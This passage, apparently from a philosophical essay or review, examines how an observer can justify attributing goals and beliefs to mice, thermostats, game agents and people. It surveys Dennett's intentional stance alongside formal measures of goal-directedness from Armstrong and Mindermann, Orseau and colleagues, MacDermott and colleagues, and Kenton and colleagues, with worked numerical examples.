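| Rational, with a goal | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest value |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goal | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest value |
| No goal, fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Goes to the hole without the cat, whatever the values |

The rational mouse values going to the cat at 0 and going to the other hole at 1. It picks the higher number, so it avoids the cat. The anti-rational mouse values going to the other hole at −1, which is lower than its value for going to the cat, but it always picks the lower number, so it avoids the cat too. The third mouse values both actions equally, and its rule takes it away from the cat. An observer could not tell which mouse this is by watching more of its choices, because all three do the same thing in every situation the policy covers.

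A preference for simpler explanations does little to rule out the stranger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A program that generates any fitting pair needs very little extra code to recover the policy, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward function. Given the policy, another short piece of code can build any of the three pairs in the table. To build the rational one, for example, the code defines a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. So the shortest program for each of the three is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest explanation that fits, provided the programming language can express these steps briefly.

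The same reasoning applies to an explanation that people would find sensible, in which a person has ordinary goals and some human failings. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. We therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites by preferring simpler explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. One reason they give is that a full account of someone's biases needs a great deal of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, a kind of difference that a full account would have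 to include. The argument about reversed goals doesn't depend on this conjecture.

The observer can still predict what the mouse will do, but the ambiguity matters when she wants to say what the mouse wants or give it what it wants. She should keep the cat away if the first explanation is right and bring it closer if the second is. If she knows nothing about the goal, she has no safe choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, whatever an assistant in this position does, its loss under some possible goal will be at least half the largest possible loss.

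Dennett's rationality assumption excludes the anti-rational mouse, but the judge can't infer that assumption from the mouse's behaviour. The judge can't infer it from natural selection alone either, because selection favours mice that avoid cats, and all three mice do. Dennett also needs his rule that a creature has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort *normative assumptions*, and infer that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann deny that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, so a rule based on biological needs is at best a rough guide to what people want.

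Their result also makes it harder to accommodate Stich's point about bad reasoning. Each allowance the judge makes for bad reasoning lets more combinations of goals and planners fit what she sees. She can safely make an allowance only if she has evidence of that particular failing, as Stich does when he knows that young children are bad at sums.

### Making the prediction risky

The judge can avoid some of these problems by writing down her ascriptions before the test. The values in the table came from a policy the observer already had, so a judge who has seen only a few of the mouse's choices couldn't fill them in. She would have to say what the mouse wants in terms that apply to situations she hasn't seen. If she says it wants to avoid cats and the next test has a dog at one hole, she must also say beforehand whether dogs count as a danger. With her ascriptions written down, she can also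 compare her record with a rival's, using a numerical measure of predictive success if she has one.

She should then vary the situation. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", on which we can legitimately attribute beliefs and wants only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A mouse might run from a cat, wait for it to leave or take a longer route to the cheese, and the same goal explains all these different movements. A thermostat doesn't meet the condition, because a single mechanical description covers everything it does. Dennett is also more hesitant to attribute beliefs where behaviour adapts poorly. A newly hatched duckling follows the first moving thing it sees, and he would say that it "believes" the thing is its mother only with quotation marks round the verb.

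Some situations give the judge no useful variation. Skinner's boxes, in which an animal usually presses a bar for food, leave room for hardly any other sensible movement. Dennett parodies them by imagining a mathematician strapped into one, able to move only his head. In front of him is a card with the question "How much is seven times five?", and within reach of his forehead are two buttons marked 35 and 34. After a few shocks to his feet, a voice says "Answer now!" Dennett predicts that the mathematician, even without training, will usually press 35. Any law an observer might state connecting the sound to the head movement holds only because the box leaves the man one way to give the answer he knows is right.

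Moving the bar away from the trained mouse distinguishes the two kinds of description, since only the goal of getting food predicts a fifth step. But the mouse can see the bar's new position, so this test doesn't distinguish the facts from what the mouse takes them to be. The Müller-Lyer illusion does, because the two lines are equal but one looks longer. The man trained to pick the longer line should press the button under the one that looks longer.

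The judge could create a similar gap for the mouse with the cat and the cheese. She lets the mouse see the cat on the left, lowers a screen, and moves the cat to the right without the mouse noticing. If the mouse acts on its information, it should still go right, towards the cat. If its movements depend on where the cat really is, it should go left. She needs to check beforehand that mice can't hear or smell a cat through the screen. Otherwise, she could explain a move to the left by saying that this mouse heard or smelled the cat. Even if the mouse goes right, this wouldn't rule out the anti-rational mouse, which would also move away from where it took the cat to be.

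## Testing whether the prediction beats its rivals

A judge who writes her predictions down in advance can still predict perfectly by ascribing beliefs and goals that nobody would accept. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes the lectern in a lecture hall as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would therefore stay put, and it does. A thermostat is only a slightly less trivial example. If it "believes" the room is cold and "wants" it to be warm, it should switch on the heating, and it does.

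Dennett rules out the lectern because, as with the alarm clock, treating it as an agent adds nothing to what everyone could already predict. So the judge has to check her prediction against what happens and also compare it with the predictions she could have made from the physical or design stance.

### Why accuracy admits everything

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that a judge can describe any system, not just the lectern, as pursuing a goal. In their framework, a system receives an input and produces an output at each step, possibly with some randomness. The judge imagines an environment for the system and an event that counts as success. She may ascribe this environment to the system if no other behaviour would make success more likely to happen there at least once. The imagined environment covers both what the system wants and what it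 takes its surroundings to be, so it doesn't have to resemble the real one.

Some of these ascriptions are empty because they make success impossible whatever the system does, so everything it could do is equally good. But McGregor and colleagues show that, for any system whose behaviour involves no chance, a judge can always find an environment in which the system's actual behaviour is the only best one. For example, she can suppose that any departure from that behaviour would make success impossible. If she ascribes this belief about moving to a lectern, its only best option is to stay still.

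Requiring the system's beliefs to change sensibly as it receives new inputs doesn't exclude such ascriptions. McGregor and colleagues also prove that if an ascription fits now, an updated version of it will fit at the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, except that the system must also reason as if it hadn't succeeded yet. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first move and landing in room X, and otherwise fails and lands in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. If the agent only needs to succeed once, it should choose B, even though it is probably in X. The guarantee that an updated ascription will fit can fail for systems with limited memory, but it holds for systems without such limits, including the lectern.

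McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to rank the ascriptions that fit. It also can't distinguish believing that a jar holds seven biscuits from believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although someone might believe one and not the other.

We can't rank the predictions by accuracy either, because a complete physical description will usually be at least as accurate as any ascription of goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. One of its networks plays well even without searching ahead. Somebody with the full list of that network's weights could calculate what it will do, but the list is enormous and looks arbitrary. The intentional prediction is worth making here because "it wants to win at go" is so much shorter. For a falling stone, the physical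 prediction is better. A judge who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give her directly.

The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

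### Comparing goals with rules

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the judge describes it by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They call it an *agent* if she describes it by a goal and assumes it usually takes the best action to reach that goal. Both descriptions give a probability for each thing the system might do next, so she can compare them on the same behaviour.

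Suppose an object in a maze makes ten moves. Each move had a probability of 0.8 under the hypothesis that the object is heading for some cheese, and 0.5 under the best rival rule. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, under the first hypothesis and 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, under the second. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is about 110. The judge then has to multiply this by her prior odds, meaning how likely she thought the first hypothesis was relative to the second before she saw any moves. If she thought there was one agent for every thousand devices among objects of this kind, the result is 0.11, so the odds are still about nine to one against the object being an agent. Five more moves predicted equally well would raise the likelihood ratio to about 1,150, and the object would then be slightly more likely to be an agent than a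 device.

Prior odds can also reflect the length of a description. In the most general version of the method, each extra bit halves a description's prior probability. A goal that takes ten more bits to write down than the rival rule therefore starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000, and ten moves like the ones above don't quite bring those odds back to even.

The judge must still decide what counts against a description. A device's rule can contain a goal and a planner for reaching it, so if she counts only length, the agent description can never beat the device description by much more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues warn that if she also counts computing time against devices but ignores the time agents spend planning, everything may come out as an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of each goal twice.

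They tested a simpler version on a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moved around the grid along paths the experimenter could choose. The device descriptions were rules that picked the triangle's next direction based on its last move and whatever was in the square ahead. The agent descriptions had only four goals, one for each balloon. The prior odds were even. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gave to the whole path. Lower is better, and a difference of one unit, called a nat, is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

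| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

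These results match what most people would probably say about the paths. The straight run favours the agent by about 940 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because the balloon was so hard to reach that getting there at all was good evidence of a goal. But the 940 to 1 figure depends on the short list of four goals, each of which started with a quarter of the agent's probability. With a thousand equally likely goals, each would start with a thousandth, and the odds would fall to about 4 to 1 unless some of the new goals also predicted the straight run well.

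The switching case shows when a judge can explain a surprise by saying that the system changed its mind. The agent description scored 92.1 and lost to the device description when it didn't allow a switch, and won when it did. But a switch after twenty steps lowers the probability by a factor of up to about 84, because the judge has to allow for when the switch happens and which of the four balloons comes next. She can use this explanation only where it improves the later predictions by enough to outweigh that reduction.

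Comparing only two kinds of description can favor one that is useless for prediction. For the random path, the calculation gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but guessing among the four directions would have scored 138.6, which is better than either description.

Orseau and colleagues also leave out the design stance. Their devices are closer to it than to the physical stance in one respect, since a rule about turning at walls doesn't mention what the triangle is made of. But a design prediction also uses what the judge knows about what the parts are for, which their method doesn't include.

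### Measuring the improvement over chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use chance as the rival in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Under their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), a system's choice is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict the choice well by assuming the system optimises that function. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

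The judge starts with a causal model that shows what the system observes, what it can choose and what its choices affect. She then needs to know what to expect from a system with the goal she has in mind. She shouldn't expect perfect choices, because a mouse can want cheese and be clumsy. So for every average level of utility that the system could achieve, she finds the most random way of behaving that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximising it keeps her from assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. This gives her a set of model policies covering every level of competence. She picks the one that best predicts the system's real behaviour and subtracts the score she would have got by treating all the options as equally likely:

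MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the model policies, d is the system's choice, s is what it observes before choosing, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour.

For a single decision, a model policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). β measures how consistently the system pursues the goal. If β is zero, the policy chooses at random, and as β grows, the policy comes closer to always choosing the best option.

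MacDermott and colleagues work through the example of a mouse that sees cheese on one side and can go towards it or away. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The model policy that best predicts the mouse also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. This requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes going to the cheese four times as likely as going away. The policy's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing between the two directions with equal probability would give ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

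| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Never | −∞ | 0.69 |

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always takes it. They accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. As an option, they suggest making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. Neither version of the score would distinguish Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational mouse from a rational mouse with the opposite goal, because the two behave the same way.

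The 80% in this table is how often the mouse goes to the cheese, unlike the 0.8 in the example of the ten moves, where the object made the favoured move every time. A mouse that goes to the cheese in eight trials out of ten also makes two moves that count against the hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio against guessing is only about 7. Over ten trials, that ratio corresponds to a score of 0.19 nats per trial.

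This measure compares the goal only with chance, so a thermostat does well on it. If it always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one, it scores 0.69 nats at each reading, the same as the perfect mouse. The score shows that the goal predicts better than guessing, but a one-line rule would too, so the judge still needs to compare the goal with the rule. The lectern's score depends on how the judge describes its options. If staying put is the only option, n is 1 and the score is zero. If she also counts moving as an option, the lectern scores 0.69 for the goal of staying put, because it never moves. She should count something as an option only if she has independent evidence that the system can do it.

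When a system makes many decisions in a row, the best β is harder to find. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess for β, works backwards from the last decision to find the model policy for that value, and compares the average utility that the model and the real system obtain. It raises β if the real system does better and lowers it if the real system does worse, repeating the process until the two utilities match. A second version handles unknown goals by also adjusting the utility function, which is represented by a neural network. This search may not find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score. Both versions require the judge to be able to run different policies in the system's environment, so the score can't be calculated from recordings alone.

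The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without landing on the cliff squares between them. Wind moves it an extra square up with probability 0.3. It gains 10 points in the goal square and loses 10 on the cliff and 1 anywhere else. MacDermott and colleagues first scored policies that acted at random some of the time and otherwise chose the best action. With 10% random actions, the score was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. With 50%, these fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90% both were below 0.1.

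The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprisingly large, since the agent took the best action for the real reward nine times out of ten. This is probably because the model policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little. Random actions near a cliff often lose a lot, so the agent scored as if the reward hardly affected its behavior. This is a version of Stich's problem with the boy who gives the wrong change. The measure includes an assumption about which mistakes are normal, and a system that makes other mistakes will get a low score for a goal it really has.

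In the second experiment the policies were optimal, and the goal grew from one square to four. The scores for the environment's reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as a decrease, although the score rose slightly at the last step. They explain that many policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the search chose the utility function, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal that was harder to reach by luck. The search apparently missed the best utility function for the one-square goal, since it found a score of 34.3 when the true reward gave 37.8.

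### Changing what the actions do

A score of this kind covers only the situations the system encounters. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first steps take them to different parts of the grid. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that changes the situation. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions had different effects.

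Kenton and colleagues' example of a system that fails is a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a valve would, and Orseau and colleagues' method might count it as an agent because the method is based only on what the rock does. But if the pipe were wider, the rock wouldn't adapt. Kenton and colleagues also object that comparing description lengths doesn't work well for systems with very few possible behaviours. The description of a single choice between left and right is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

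Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. Now the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Going left becomes the better choice, because it now gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese should switch to going left, while a mouse with a habit of going right should keep going right. Moving the cheese so that it is usually on the left provides a similar test.

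We can also test whether the mouse cares about being on the right or only about the cheese by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means. Kenton and colleagues use this test to separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it merely uses. MEG often can't separate the two. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system's MEG score will be at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one.

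The mouse has to know about the changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice many times so that it can learn. A mouse that keeps going right after a single unannounced change may still want the cheese but have out-of-date information. The judge needs to check that the system has information about the change before she concludes anything from its failure to adapt.

This test shows whether the thermostat has a goal or only follows a rule. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. A system that wanted the room warm, and knew about the wiring, would stop switching the heater on when the room was cold. A thermostat will keep switching it on, making the room colder. But Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an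 agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training ends, the policy is fixed and generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. The training process would have produced a different policy if the change had been present during training, so the process counts as an agent even if the finished policy doesn't.

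This result is a problem for a judge who wants to predict what a finished system will do next. If a fixed policy reliably reaches its target in a wide range of situations, ascribing a goal to it may still be the easiest way to predict its behavior, even though the policy would fail on rewired equipment. It seems better to treat the test as showing the conditions under which the ascribed goal predicts well. Ascribing a goal to a thermostat predicts its behavior well while the heater works normally and badly otherwise, so the judge should know whether she is relying on the heater working normally.

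The verdict also depends on how the judge draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, the method finds two agents. The actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to rate them accurately. In a model with fewer variables, the method finds a single agent that has reason to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate. MacDermott and colleagues complain that the method also requires the judge to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice in a model of a mouse and its cheese. Without those labels, the method finds no agent in essentially the same model. MEG doesn't require the labels, and it gives a score rather than a yes or no.

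### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They support this with variations on the mouse-and-cheese example, most of which challenge MEG.

In one variation there is no cheese. Every way of behaving is then equally good at getting cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard argue that wandering at random becomes indistinguishable from pursuing it, and that the definition is too permissive. MEG largely answers this objection, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. This applies to every mouse in a grid without cheese, and to a stone that can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but reply that zero is also the highest score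 available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but it isn't much of a problem if the score is treated as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about which mice want cheese.

The example raises a problem if the mouse is mistaken. Suppose it smells cheese that isn't there and always follows the smell. Dennett's criterion allows for false information, so the judge can predict the mouse successfully by saying that it wants cheese and takes the smell to come from cheese. But its MEG score for the goal of getting cheese is zero, because nothing it does in the real grid affects whether it gets any. The judge could instead calculate the score using the situation as the mouse takes it to be. McGregor and colleagues' result shows that she could make almost anything fit if she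 were free to choose the imagined surroundings, so she would need separate evidence of how the mouse takes things to be.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. They think that whether the proof covers this case depends on how the judge formalises it, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. But the proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. If the goal is simply to end up in the black hole, this condition holds and the score is zero. A mouse that always went in from the left could score highly for the goal of entering from the left, but that is a different goal, supported by a real difference in behaviour.

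Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece, any piece, something to stop its hunger, or cheese now but not later. Their example is a tennis player who may want to win the match, or to win it within a certain time. The judge can test some of these possibilities, for instance by swapping in a different kind of cheese, but there will always be finer distinctions she hasn't tested. MEG doesn't solve this problem, and in CliffWorld it gave the narrower goal a higher score although the agent was optimising the broader one. For prediction, the judge only needs to distinguish goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations she cares about. But the objection still holds if she wants to know which single goal the mouse really has.

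The last case has two mice, which smell the same cheese and choose their moves at the same time. If they are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. One mouse might move away from the cheese as a bluff. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal models behind MEG assume a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond to its strategy. They add that methods from game theory become impractical because the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

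If the second mouse's habits are stable, a judge can avoid some of this by treating it as part of the first mouse's environment and scoring the first mouse in the usual way. This stops working if the second mouse adapts, because changing the first mouse's policy would change the second's behavior, and the score would depend on how long the judge gave it to adjust. Kenton and colleagues' method can handle several agents with different goals, but it has trouble when the agents cooperate. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a model of a person and a robot assistant with the same utility function, it assigned all the decisions to one agent. So the objection still applies to groups, and it also limits what a judge can conclude about a single system that spends its time responding to others.

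Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that separates a system's goals from its abilities. It first estimates the abilities, then compares the system's behaviour with the best they would allow. Rajcic and Søgaard think this could help with the stone and the black hole. Their own proposal is to put systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe their behaviour under different constraints, without trying to identify their goals. The judge would learn how a system behaves in those simulations, but to predict its behaviour in a new situation, she would again need some account of what carries over.

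## What successful prediction shows about the system

Suppose a judge has tested a mouse as carefully as she can. She wrote down its goals and information beforehand, moved the cheese around, and predicted the mouse's choices better than anyone using a simple rule. Treating the mouse as wanting the cheese is therefore useful for predicting its choices. Whether it really wants the cheese is a further question, which Dennett answered in three different ways over twenty years.

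In 1971 Dennett treated ascribing beliefs to a system as a useful device. His definition leaves open whether an intentional system really has beliefs, and whether something counts as one depends on who wants to predict it and how they try to. On this view, successful prediction shows that the method suits the system, but very little about how the system works. Because the predictions rest on what it would be rational to do, Dennett denies that their success can confirm or refute any particular account of the system's design. For example, two chess programs built on different principles might both play the move their opponent expects.

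By 1981 Dennett held that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. *True Believers* takes something from each of two views that people usually treat as the only options. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that outsiders can only guess at. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it, and that the only way to confirm it is to check how well the stance predicts. A man believes that the shop is shut if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of him. So once a judge has found the best interpretation of the mouse, there is no further fact about what it wants.

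Neither answer explains why the predictions succeed. Dennett imagines that astrology worked on some people. We could call them "astrological systems", but we would still want to know why it worked, and the astrologers might have no idea. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers an explanation of why the intentional stance works. Nobody can predict pure randomness, so a method that predicts well must be using some order in the world. Talk of beliefs and desires describes that order. The mouse wants cheese in the sense that its behaviour has the pattern this description picks out.

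### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that if being a believer consists in being predictable, it seems to matter who is making the predictions. Suppose Martians are such good physicists that they can predict Wall Street particle by particle, including, days in advance, the ink marks on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They don't need the intentional stance or even the design stance. If people count as believers only because nobody can predict them in any other way, then to the Martians we aren't believers, and whether we have beliefs depends on the observer's limitations.

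Dennett replies with the case of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors by phone. The Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But the market would have carried on the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or if someone else had placed the order. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who hasn't understood what an engine is because they don't realise that different devices could serve as its spark plug.

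He then imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone. She says "Hello, dear", asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating every turn of the journey, including how the car slows at a junction and avoids a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no notion of belief.

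A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could also have predicted the human's prediction, since the human is made of particles too. Dennett accepts this, but he thinks the Martian would still be baffled that something with so little information about the car had produced a true sentence about where it would end up.

It is less clear what the Martians would fail to know. If they can calculate any outcome, they can calculate what would have happened had the broker used his other hand. They could repeat this for thousands of variations and find that the market behaves the same way in each, so they need not miss any particular fact about the market. They would still lack a reason to group these variations together and a quick way to tell which other movements belong in the group. But the movements have the same effect on the market whether or not anyone groups them,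 so Dennett can fairly say that the pattern is objective. It doesn't follow that the broker's brain contains a distinct part corresponding to his wish for the shares, and Dennett treats that as a separate empirical question.

Dennett admits that the story has a flaw. A Martian who bets with a human is already treating that human as having beliefs. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to apply the concepts of belief and desire to us, but couldn't lack them, because anyone who predicts and communicates has to see themselves as an intentional system. The argument about the broker doesn't need this conclusion, because the pattern, if it exists, doesn't depend on whether the Martians could manage without the concepts.

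### How much shorter the description has to be

Some things are objective but not worth knowing about. Dennett's example is the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as precisely defined as an object's centre of gravity, and equally abstract, but scientists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces. Dennett thinks beliefs are like centres of gravity, so he needs a way to say when a pattern is really there, and he borrows one from information theory.

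Dennett's example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. A computer then changes some of the dots at random. Someone sending the exact picture can list all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits, or describe the bars and list the exceptions. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". If there is no such description, the data are random.

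We can work out how much the bars save. If a proportion p of the dots are wrong, an efficient code needs about 900 × H(p) bits to specify the exceptions, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 1% of the dots wrong, specifying the exceptions takes about 73 bits, and describing the bars takes only a few more. With 25% wrong, as in two of Dennett's pictures, the exceptions take about 730 bits. The bars are still easy to see, but the saving is less than a fifth of the original 900 bits. With half the dots wrong, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so there is no saving. Dennett is reluctant to say that the bars are still there in such a picture, even though the program that made it started with them.

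Sending a name for each picture instead of its listing would not shorten the message. Dennett points out that the naming system would have to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so the names would need to be as long as the listings. For the same reason, a judge who explains each thing an animal does by a new desire to do exactly that ends up with a description no shorter than a list of what the animal did.

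A pattern can exist even if nobody notices it. If we rewrote one of the noisier pictures as a string of digits and letters, nobody would see the bars, but the short description would still be available. Chess experts can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but do much worse when the same pieces are in random positions. The experts recognize patterns that are already in the real position and that a beginner misses.

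Dennett's most useful example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. This rule alone determines how the grid changes, so anyone with enough patience can predict everything that happens in it. Yet mathematicians have shown that the grid could in principle contain a general-purpose computer, which could play chess. A version that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion cells.

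Someone who could read the cells as chess could predict them by looking for White's best move, while anyone else would have to apply the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess reader would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might drift in and break the machine, but her method would work. This supports Dennett's reply to Nozick, because everyone looking at the grid knows its physics completely, as the Martians do, and reading the cells as chess still saves them most of the computation.

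Dennett argues that a pattern like this can have effects, and that the cells or neurons don't do everything. His example is a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and changing its colour or lettering will matter less than changing what it means to the people passing. We can test this by changing one thing at a time, which is the usual way to identify causes.

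However, the compression test is too permissive. "It wants to stay where it is" is far shorter than a list of the lectern's positions over an hour, but so is "it stays where it is". Being shorter than the full list therefore can't show that a description needs to mention wants, and the real pattern might be the one a rival rule describes.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a large degree, a short program can interpret it that way. In the Game of Life, a short rule might match groups of cells to chess moves. If the only available rule were a list as long as the game itself, it would be more accurate to say that the list, rather than the cells, contained the chess.

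### Two patterns in one person

A person's behaviour may contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, and both predict her well, but each makes some mistakes and puts them down to noise. Sometimes they disagree about something serious, such as whether Ella will take her own life. If Brown predicts that she will and turns out to be right, that doesn't prove his interpretation is better, because Jones may have done better on other occasions and there may be no pattern in their successes that would help either of them to improve. Dennett thinks that in such a case nothing deeper could settle which beliefs Ella really has.

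The philosopher Donald Davidson also accepts that several interpretations can fit one person, but he compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for recording the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do, while switching temperature scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze.

Dennett doesn't expect many cases like Ella's in practice. In *True Believers*, he uses an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compares interpretation to breaking a code. A short coded message may have two unrelated solutions that both make sense, but this becomes less likely as the message gets longer. People do so many different things that two thoroughly different interpretations are unlikely to fit them equally well. A system that does only a few things is more like a short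 message, so a judge should be less confident that hers is the only interpretation that fits.

### When goals explain better than chemistry

A complete chemical explanation of what an animal does would be deeper and more precise than any explanation in terms of what it wants. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett asks why we shouldn't always prefer the chemical explanation, and considers four answers. One is that some movements have no chemical explanation, which he says nobody now believes. Another is that we often don't know the chemistry, but that excuse lasts only until somebody works it out. A third is that we need no justification, because we are free to look at an animal however we like. Bennett thinks Dennett too often sounds as if he holds this third view, and that it is why thermostats count as having intentionality and why Dennett's critics are infuriated.

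Bennett argues that a goal can meet his unity condition where chemistry can't. He imagines an aquatic animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover everything it does, so we have no reason to mention wanting food. Now suppose the animal gets food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. These occasions have in common only that the animal could do something to get food and did it. Each episode still has a chemical explanation, but no single chemical explanation covers just this set. Someone who knows that the animal wants food can make predictions like "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which the separate chemical explanations don't provide.

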